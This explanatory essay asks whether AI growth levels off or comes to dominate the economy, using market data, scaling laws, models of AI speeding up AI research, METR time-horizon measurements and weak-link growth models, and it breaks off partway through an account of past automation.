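# Whether AI levels off before it dominates the economy, and which measurements would show it

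## What it would mean for AI to level off or to dominate the economy

Generative AI systems write text and computer code, make images and, increasingly, carry out whole jobs on a computer from a written instruction. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI article, puts the whole market at close to $200 billion a year in August 2026, based on an estimate by the research firm Exponential View. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for the same year. The generative AI market is therefore equal to about 0.16 percent of world output.

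That share is growing very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue, usually of one month, scaled up to a year) at $81 billion and its rival OpenAI's at about $70 billion. The August total is therefore already out of date, but even a $300 billion market would be less than a quarter of one percent of world output.

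A market that triples every year would grow from $200 billion to the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye make a similar calculation, which they call very naive, and conclude only that either growth will slow within about six years or AI will have reshaped the economy. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. AI could level off as an industry of one or two trillion dollars, or it could keep growing until it does most of the work that people are now paid to do.

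### Capability, economic return and market size

Saturation means a lasting fall in the growth of some measure as it nears a ceiling, and people often cause confusion by not saying which measure they mean. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. Economic return is what a further gain in capability is worth to the people who use it. Market size is the total amount customers pay. Any of these can level off while the others rise.

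AI capability, the return on improving it, and the size of its market can move in different directions. Suppose a company sells machine translation of appliance manuals, and its system stops improving at an error rate that is fine for manuals but too high for legal contracts. Capability has levelled off, but the market will keep growing for years as new manufacturers sign up, and the return on further capability is as high as ever because one more improvement would open up the contract business. If the system keeps improving but there is no contract business to win, capability rises and the return on it is nil, because a manual with one mistake in 10,000 words sells no more washing machines than a manual with one in 5,000. Or suppose each improvement does open up a valuable new kind of document, but three competitors start selling equally good systems. If the price per word drops by 90 percent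 and customers order five times as many words, total spending halves even though the technology is still improving.

Anthropic's accounts show a mild case of this. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 while usage rose, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. This slowdown isn't yet evidence of a ceiling, because revenue growing by 47 percent a quarter would more than quadruple in a year.

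### S-curves and diffusion

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which uptake starts slowly, climbs steeply, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The growth rate is 99 percent of its original value at one percent of the ceiling, and half its original value at the halfway mark. Because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like growth with no ceiling, fast growth today is weak evidence about how far it will go.

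Long runs of growth also tend to consist of several S-curves, each starting as the last one slows, and You and Bye read AI revenue partly in this way. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised the company's revenue more than tenfold, to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. It sped up again when coding agents, systems that write and run software with little supervision, crossed some threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Growth may soon slow again unless AI can move on to something comparable, such as large projects or office work outside programming.

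Every such climb is partly diffusion, the spread of an existing capability through firms and households, which continues after capability stops improving. You and Bye reckon that if the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI passed $300 billion a year and all progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry. Diffusion can also be very slow. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary on the range of economic forecasts, gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerization. Revenue can therefore be a misleading measure of capability, since it can rise for years after capability has stalled or lag for years behind a capability that firms haven't worked out how to use.

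### Three things "dominate" could mean

The claim that AI will dominate the economy could mean that AI companies will collect most of the revenue, that AI will do most of the work that people now do for pay, or that nearly all income will go to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software, data centres) and almost none to workers. The term "economic dominance" is best kept for the state in which AI and the capital it runs on do most of the work, because people usually cite the other two outcomes as signs of that state, although they are unreliable signs.

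Adding up AI firms' revenues counts some money more than once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor pays roughly $60 of this to Anthropic or OpenAI for the use of their models, and the model developer pays roughly $30 of that to a cloud company for computing. The three firms' revenues add up to $190, although the customer spent only $100. Value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms, counts each dollar once. It is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the model developer and at most $30 for the cloud company, which also has to buy electricity. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all sectors, so a measure of AI's share of the economy has to use value added too. Exponential View's estimate removes the double counting between AI firms but leaves out China,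 as 李 notes in *AI季度收入首超折旧成本*.

AI could do most of the work in an economy yet account for little of the spending, because its work would be cheap. Suppose households spend $100 evenly across 100 tasks, all done by people. AI takes over 90 of them, and competition cuts the price of each from a dollar to a cent. If households still want the tasks in the same proportions, they now pay 90 cents for the AI tasks and $10 for the ten that still need people. AI does 90 percent of the tasks but accounts for about 8 percent of the spending. Farming followed roughly this pattern. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu remarks that agriculture's share of the economy plummeted once machines could do the ploughing and harvesting.

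The result depends heavily on the extreme assumption of fixed proportions. Economists describe the general case with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. Fixed proportions are the case σ = 0. In the example, the ratio of spending on AI tasks to spending on human tasks starts at 9 and becomes 9 × 0.01^(1−σ) after the price of AI tasks falls to a hundredth of its starting level.

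| σ | AI's share of spending after the price fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 99.9% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, no amount of the cheap tasks makes up for a lack of the scarce ones, and spending shifts towards the scarce ones. Above 1, buyers purchase so much more of the cheap tasks that spending on them rises despite the lower price. AI has taken over the same 90 tasks at the same price in every row, so a small share of revenue can't by itself show that AI does little of the work.

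Income shares don't always track the other two meanings either. National income divides into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of full automation, find that the labour share falls towards zero under most standard assumptions once machines can substitute for workers generally. But they also describe an exception in which machines build more machines without human help, consumer goods still need people, and σ between people and machines in making those goods is exactly 1. Growth then takes off while the labour share stays constant. They rightly treat this as an edge case, since the result holds only at that exact value of σ. In another case, some natural resource is in fixed supply and has no substitute, so its owners receive nearly all the income,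 whoever owns the AI. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

If machines are good but imperfect replacements for people, wages can rise quickly even as labour's share of income falls towards zero, because total output can rise much faster than wages. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend significant amounts on horses and sailboats, long after motors took over nearly all of their work.

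### Another electricity, or a replacement for workers

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. That period included electrification, the chemical industry and the computer, yet Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, observes that these revolutions are hard to find on a chart of growth. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. They are useful almost everywhere, take decades to absorb, and make a country permanently richer without permanently raising its growth rate. The obvious guess is that AI will be another one.

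Clancy takes the mechanism behind that bet from a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose it takes an enormous number of different tasks to invent enough to keep growth at 2 percent, and researchers can't skip any of them. Each year machines take over one percent of the tasks, and the people they free move to the remaining tasks. Each year invention also gets harder, so every task needs one percent more labour. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent. On this account, automation has been going on all along, and it appears in the statistics as steady growth. Breaking the pattern would take much faster automation, or the automation of every task.

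Those who expect a break reply that electricity and computers never replaced a whole worker. An economy can accumulate machines out of what it saves, but it can't accumulate workers in the same way. While machines need workers beside them, the shortage of workers holds output back, and growth has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek place the present economy here, with σ between capital and labour no higher than 1. They then take the opposite extreme, in which a machine can do anything a worker can:

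Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K the stock of machines, L the fixed number of workers, and A and B the productivity of each. The number of workers no longer limits growth. Machines build machines, so output grows exponentially even if A never improves, and the labour share, BL/(AK + BL), shrinks towards zero. If A improves too, the growth rate rises. Besiroglu, at the time associate director of Epoch, adds that AI systems could also do research, so a richer economy could afford more of them and get more ideas. This kind of self-reinforcing growth motivates the economist William Nordhaus's question of whether an "economic singularity" is coming.

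In spring 2023, the two debaters, Besiroglu and Clancy, estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent, though Besiroglu concluded that anything from 25 to 75 percent would be a fair balance of the evidence. Published forecasts vary even more widely. AI Frontiers cites estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade that range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent.

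The two camps agree on more than one would guess from those numbers. Clancy expects advanced AI to raise growth somewhat, and he accepts that machines able to do every task would set off the feedback Besiroglu describes. They disagree mainly about how long some tasks will still need people. Jones calls such tasks weak links, meaning that total output can't do without them and is held back when they are scarce. He writes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, but only after the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

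We can't settle this from growth figures yet. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was growth of 3.1 percent for the world and 2.3 percent for the United States (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), and both camps would have expected growth about that ordinary. If a $200 billion market tripled over the next year, the extra $400 billion would be 0.3 percent of world output, even if none of it replaced other spending. World growth fell by more than that between 2025 and 2026. A second tripling would add about 1 percent of world output. A third, in 2029, would add nearly 3 percent, about as much as the whole world economy now grows in a year.

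## Diminishing returns in making AI more capable

The simplest reason to expect AI to level off is that each gain in capability costs more than the last. Developers train a language model by running text through a large network and adjusting it until it predicts the next word better. The error in those predictions falls in a regular way as the developers use more computing power. AI researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and it is a power law:

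error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute (the number of calculations in the training run), k is a constant and a is a small positive number. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If a is 0.15, that is about 100 times as much, and halving the error again takes about 10,000 times the original amount. If a is 0.05, the first halving alone takes about a million times as much. Fuller versions of the formula add a minimum error, because nobody can predict every next word, and only the error above that minimum shrinks in this way.

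Although each halving takes a hundred times more compute, progress can continue while developers keep raising compute exponentially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. The paper also finds that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many different tests, rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Its figures imply a rise of about 15 points each time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

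A small drop in the error rate can also make an AI system much more useful. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each part of a task that would take a human one minute. Halving that likelihood doubles the length of task the system has a 50% chance of finishing. If the likelihood falls by a constant percentage each year, that length grows exponentially.

Compute can't grow fourfold a year forever, because paying for it would eventually take the whole economy's output (chips and energy come later). Data may run short as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in AI methods comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but developers can probably produce more of the data used in later stages of training, such as exercises that a computer can grade, and AI can help.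 Other researchers find that better methods have mostly let developers get more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage needn't stop progress.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Better methods also let developers get more from the same compute. By one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Two estimates that cover every stage of training, not only the first, are higher, at 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year.

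Someone has to discover these methods, and researchers can discover each one only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that are already gone: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Economists have found the same pattern in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research. They usually describe it with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

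growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive when ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022. Past progress therefore came with an enormous increase in effort, and in this model progress would slow if effort stopped growing.

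### When research speeds itself up

AI that does AI research could supply the extra effort. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers, so doubling its efficiency doubles the research it does. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With no duplicated work, r is 1/β.

Suppose a laboratory takes one year to double its total research to date. By the end of that year its efficiency has doubled r times, so it works 2^r times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes 2/2^r years. Each later doubling also takes 2/2^r times as long as the one before it.

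| r | Years for the 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

When r is below 1, AI keeps improving but its growth rate falls, and when r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to less than eight years, no matter how many doublings there are. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to slow growth before then.

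### Why two margins have to improve

Tadepalli shows that a single value of r is not enough while AI does only part of the research. Efficiency has to improve, meaning that each unit of compute has to produce more research on the tasks AI already does. The share of research tasks that AI can do at all also has to grow. Tadepalli calls this share "capability", a narrower use of the word than usual.

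Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and becomes ever more efficient at them. All the human researchers can move to the remaining 10 percent, giving those tasks ten times as many people. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), total research can never exceed ten times what the people could do alone. At Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. The only way to keep raising the limit is to automate more of the remaining tasks, which are weak links of the kind Jones describes in the wider economy.

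Suppose AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient. A laboratory with 100 people, and enough computers to do the work of 1,000 more, has at most 1,100 researchers' worth of labour. Automating further tasks divides the same computing power among more of them.

Each margin therefore has its own return:

r_E = λη/β  and  r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

A 1 percent advance in technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. Progress sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1, and in the long run the lower one determines the speed of progress.

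Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth of efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithmic terms) by the growth of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. r_C is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the length of tasks that AI can complete, estimating that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This gives an r_C of 3.45.

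All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, though Tadepalli says this figure isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of all draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing how fast task lengths are growing, the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, would remove almost none.

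The efficiency estimate is also sensitive to what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute, and assume that total input triples each year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.10. Dividing by that rate lowers r_E to 0.84, a value at which progress fades.

### Labour, experiments and data

Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback loop more directly. Better methods raise a model's score on the ECI, a better model makes researchers more productive, and more productive researchers find better methods. They multiply the strengths of the three links and conclude that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

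Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The loop has therefore been too weak, on average, to reach the threshold. They also think the loop is getting stronger, and an average over more than a year could hide that it recently crossed the threshold.

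Several scarce inputs could weaken the loop again. If AI systems lack the judgement to choose good research problems, people still have to choose them. Testing an idea also takes compute, because researchers have to train trial models. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A laboratory that has a thousand times as many ideas but can test no more of them than before gains little, unless better judgement lets it skip most of the tests. Attempts to measure how well extra labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive. A shortage of good data could also hold back the models, however good the methods are.

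AI may also help with only some parts of AI development. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one of them almost to zero. The total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasts, it could look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

They add that the loop needs only the abilities useful for AI research, and that a computer can check the results of many of these. AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work where success is harder to judge. AI research would then speed up without bringing AI much closer to dominating the economy.

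### Whether software can accelerate alone

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts that software improvements alone could produce a dramatic acceleration. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so he expects automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. He expects experimental compute and data to become bottlenecks if the supply of thinking grows without them. He also argues that many important methods work only at large scale, so they would stop yielding gains if compute stopped growing.

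Some evidence supports this last point. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which methods improved training efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This may partly be because companies with growing computer fleets look for methods that suit large fleets. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of methods.

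Erdil gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, progress in AI methods would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments against such a speed-up "not very strong" and thought the chance would be roughly even if they fail.

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, reaches a more favourable result by modelling many feedback loops together. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarize the result as showing that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues apply the framework to AI. Better AI raises output or company revenue, which pays for more data and compute, and these make AI better. The strengths of the loops approximately add up,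 and the total must exceed 1 for growth to be explosive. A research loop with a strength of 0.6 is too weak on its own, but another 0.3 from spending on training compute and data and 0.2 from spending on research compute would bring the total to 1.1.

Erdil could accept most of this, since he thinks a broad economic acceleration is quite plausible as long as compute and data grow alongside research. The disagreement is mainly about timing. Erdil didn't expect a substantial acceleration, even in AI methods, until AI had automated much of the economy. The AI market is still a fraction of a percent of world output, so if AI caused an acceleration now, that would be evidence against his expectation. It wouldn't refute his doubts about a tenfold speed-up with a nearly fixed stock of compute.

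### Evidence of acceleration

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for such an acceleration at Anthropic by spending eleven weeks there reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

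*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence that matters most for whether AI will level off.

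The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models show a single speed-up of similar size about a year later, so Anthropic may simply have made the same change to its training later.

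Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this reading some support. Three of its four measures sped up, and a separate line for reasoning models, two to three times steeper, fit all three best. A one-time change in training should leave Anthropic's models improving at a new steady rate, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep raising that rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls the extrapolation naive.

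METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much better models speed up research. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The same speed-up across a whole research programme would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent threshold only if the two models were within about four ECI points of each other. The experiment was a single pilot on one easily measured task, so it can't show that a whole programme would speed up that much.

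### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time people need. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the AI system works, and it doesn't mean the system can do everything a person does in two hours.

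By January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. The leading models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably, and from May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* adds that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly of kinds that AI companies train for, so one or two extra successes could change the result a lot.

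*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year. These results show no sign of levelling off, but no clear acceleration either, since 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slightly longer than 89 days. The two figures are hard to compare because the tasks changed, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also draws on unreleased models.

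The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Full benchmarks and real plateaus

The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had reached 94 percent by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Scores on it can now hardly rise, whatever happens to the models. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI built a mathematics index with a formula that shows why:

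chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ−b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a test whose questions are all equally difficult, with d = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Raising its ability by 2.75 units brings the score to 94 percent, a gain of 44 points. Raising it by the same amount again brings the score to 99.6 percent, a gain of less than 6 points.

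Researchers keep replacing benchmarks with harder ones as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI reports that a co-creator of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, helped write the harder Humanity's Last Exam after models neared the top score on MMLU. The best score on the new exam was 13.4 percent at its release in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7 percent. An index such as the ECI can link old tests to new ones through models that have taken both, but it still needs some questions that the best models get wrong.

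A real capability plateau would show up on tests where models could still score much higher. Tenfold more compute would add clearly fewer than 15 points to the ECI. The time horizon would take longer and longer to double, even after METR added longer tasks, and each new model would add less to the benefit researchers get from AI. Unreleased models would have to show the same slowdown, since a company can hold back its best systems. Research effort and compute would also have to keep growing, because if companies cut spending and progress slows in proportion, the scaling law still holds.

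None of the broad measures currently shows a plateau. A plateau is most likely in work that needs judgement, but the evidence so far measures how well models do this work, not how fast they are improving at it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. A single round of testing can't show whether models have reached a ceiling on such tasks or will improve at them later. If later models keep scoring higher on the ECI but do no better on Epoch's tasks, that would be evidence of a ceiling on this kind of work.

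## How tasks that AI cannot do limit total output

Even if AI keeps improving, the weak links that Jones describes could limit how much it adds to the economy. A builder with unlimited free drawings still can't finish more houses than the electricians can wire. Economists also call this idea the O-ring theory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the usual example, the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the quality of its other parts could not prevent that.

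*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of automation, fits the model to about seventy years of American data and uses it to make projections. Many economists already saw weak links as a serious limit on growth, and the paper estimates the size of that limit.

### The weak-link formula

In the model, total output Y depends on how much of each task the economy gets done:

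Y = [sum over all tasks of α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i, α_i is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Machines or people can do each task:

Y_i = k_i K_i + l_i L_i

K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to task i, and k_i and l_i are how productive they are at it. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so production requires every task.

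The effect of unlimited AI is easiest to see when σ is 0.5. The exponent inside the brackets is then −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = sum over all tasks of α_i/Y_i

A scarce task adds a large term to this sum and holds output down. If AI makes some tasks unlimited, their terms drop to zero and the other terms stay as they were. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks contributes the same fraction of the sum as its cost share, s, which is its fraction of total spending. Removing the group leaves 1−s of the sum, so output becomes 1/(1−s) times as large. The same steps for any σ below 1 give

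new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be under 1 percent. This calculation covers only the tasks software already does. If AI lets software take over work from people, software's share of GDP (s) must also include the cost of that work.

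About two thirds of GDP goes to workers. In their second case, Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, so the cost share of cognitive work is one third. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at all of this work multiplies output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of about 19 percent (they report 18).

The result doesn't depend much on productivity being infinite. In the same model, doubling the amount of cognitive work done would raise output by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by nearly the full 19 percent. After that, AI could keep improving, but the improvements would add almost nothing to output until it could do other kinds of task.

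Much therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly across tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. They cite a survey that finds an average of 0.3 and newer studies that find values from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because when machines get cheaper, firms also hand whole tasks over to them. This makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They also take the shrinking share of national income that goes to computers as evidence that σ is below 1.

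### When freed workers move to other tasks

The 19 percent figure assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who did cognitive work, and earned half of all wages, do no other work once AI replaces them. In a real economy, many of them would look for other jobs.

Jones and Tonetti don't work out this variant for their two cases, but it takes only one more step. Imagine an economy that uses only labour. If tasks with cost share s no longer need anyone, the remaining tasks get 1/(1−s) times as many workers. Output rises by that factor on top of the earlier gain:

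new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

For cognitive work with σ = 0.3, this comes to about 1.8, a gain of 78 percent instead of 19.

| σ | Gain if freed workers stay idle | Gain if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high for a real economy, because machines already do many of the remaining tasks and extra workers wouldn't help with those. Suppose one third of income goes to machines that keep doing their current tasks, and the former cognitive workers double the labour available for everything else. Output then rises by about 48 percent at σ = 0.3. The gain would be smaller if the former cognitive workers were less productive in their new jobs than the people already doing them, and larger if firms later built more machines.

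The assumption about workers matters more as AI takes over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity. Under their formula, output becomes 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3. If the economy used only labour at the start and everyone moved to the last 5 percent of tasks, output would be 72 times as large. Weak links limit output in both cases, but the second limit is 20 times the first.

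When σ is zero, the second formula becomes 1/(1−s), which is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that if a fraction f of a program has to run one step after another, adding processors can make the program at most 1/f times as fast. Likewise, if a person still has to do a quarter of the work in a job, they can get through at most four times as much work, however good the AI is. The tenfold limit on AI research in Tadepalli's example, where people had to do 10 percent of the tasks, also follows from Amdahl's law.

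### An estimate from 2024

Before Jones and Tonetti's paper, much of the debate was about a simpler calculation in the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (about 20 percent) by the fraction of those tasks that firms would find worth automating within ten years (a little under a quarter) and by the average cost saving (about 15 percent). The result is a gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade. This would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.

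Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and calculated 0.7 points a year. That is at least seven times his estimate, but their inputs differed by less than that. The calculation multiplies three uncertain numbers, so doubling each of them makes the result eight times as large.

Both estimates are now out of date. Acemoglu took his cost savings from trials of early chatbots, which helped people write or answer customers a bit faster, and AI systems can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week. Multiplying a cost share by a cost saving also works well only when the saving is small, because σ then has little effect on the result. When costs fall by 90 percent, the result depends on how much use people can make of the cheaper tasks, which depends on σ.

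### How much automation has added so far

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on an account of past growth. In their model, a firm gains nothing at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches just when the two cost the same. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker doesn't improve much. This leads to a short equation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

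The baseline is people getting better at their tasks plus everything else that raises productivity. Total factor productivity in the US private business sector grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and the capital share averaged 35 percent. To split that growth between the baseline and automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical office records.

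To measure past automation, researchers considered hiring a team of research assistants to read the history of each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry, limited to tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle. A language model then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the private business sector's tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

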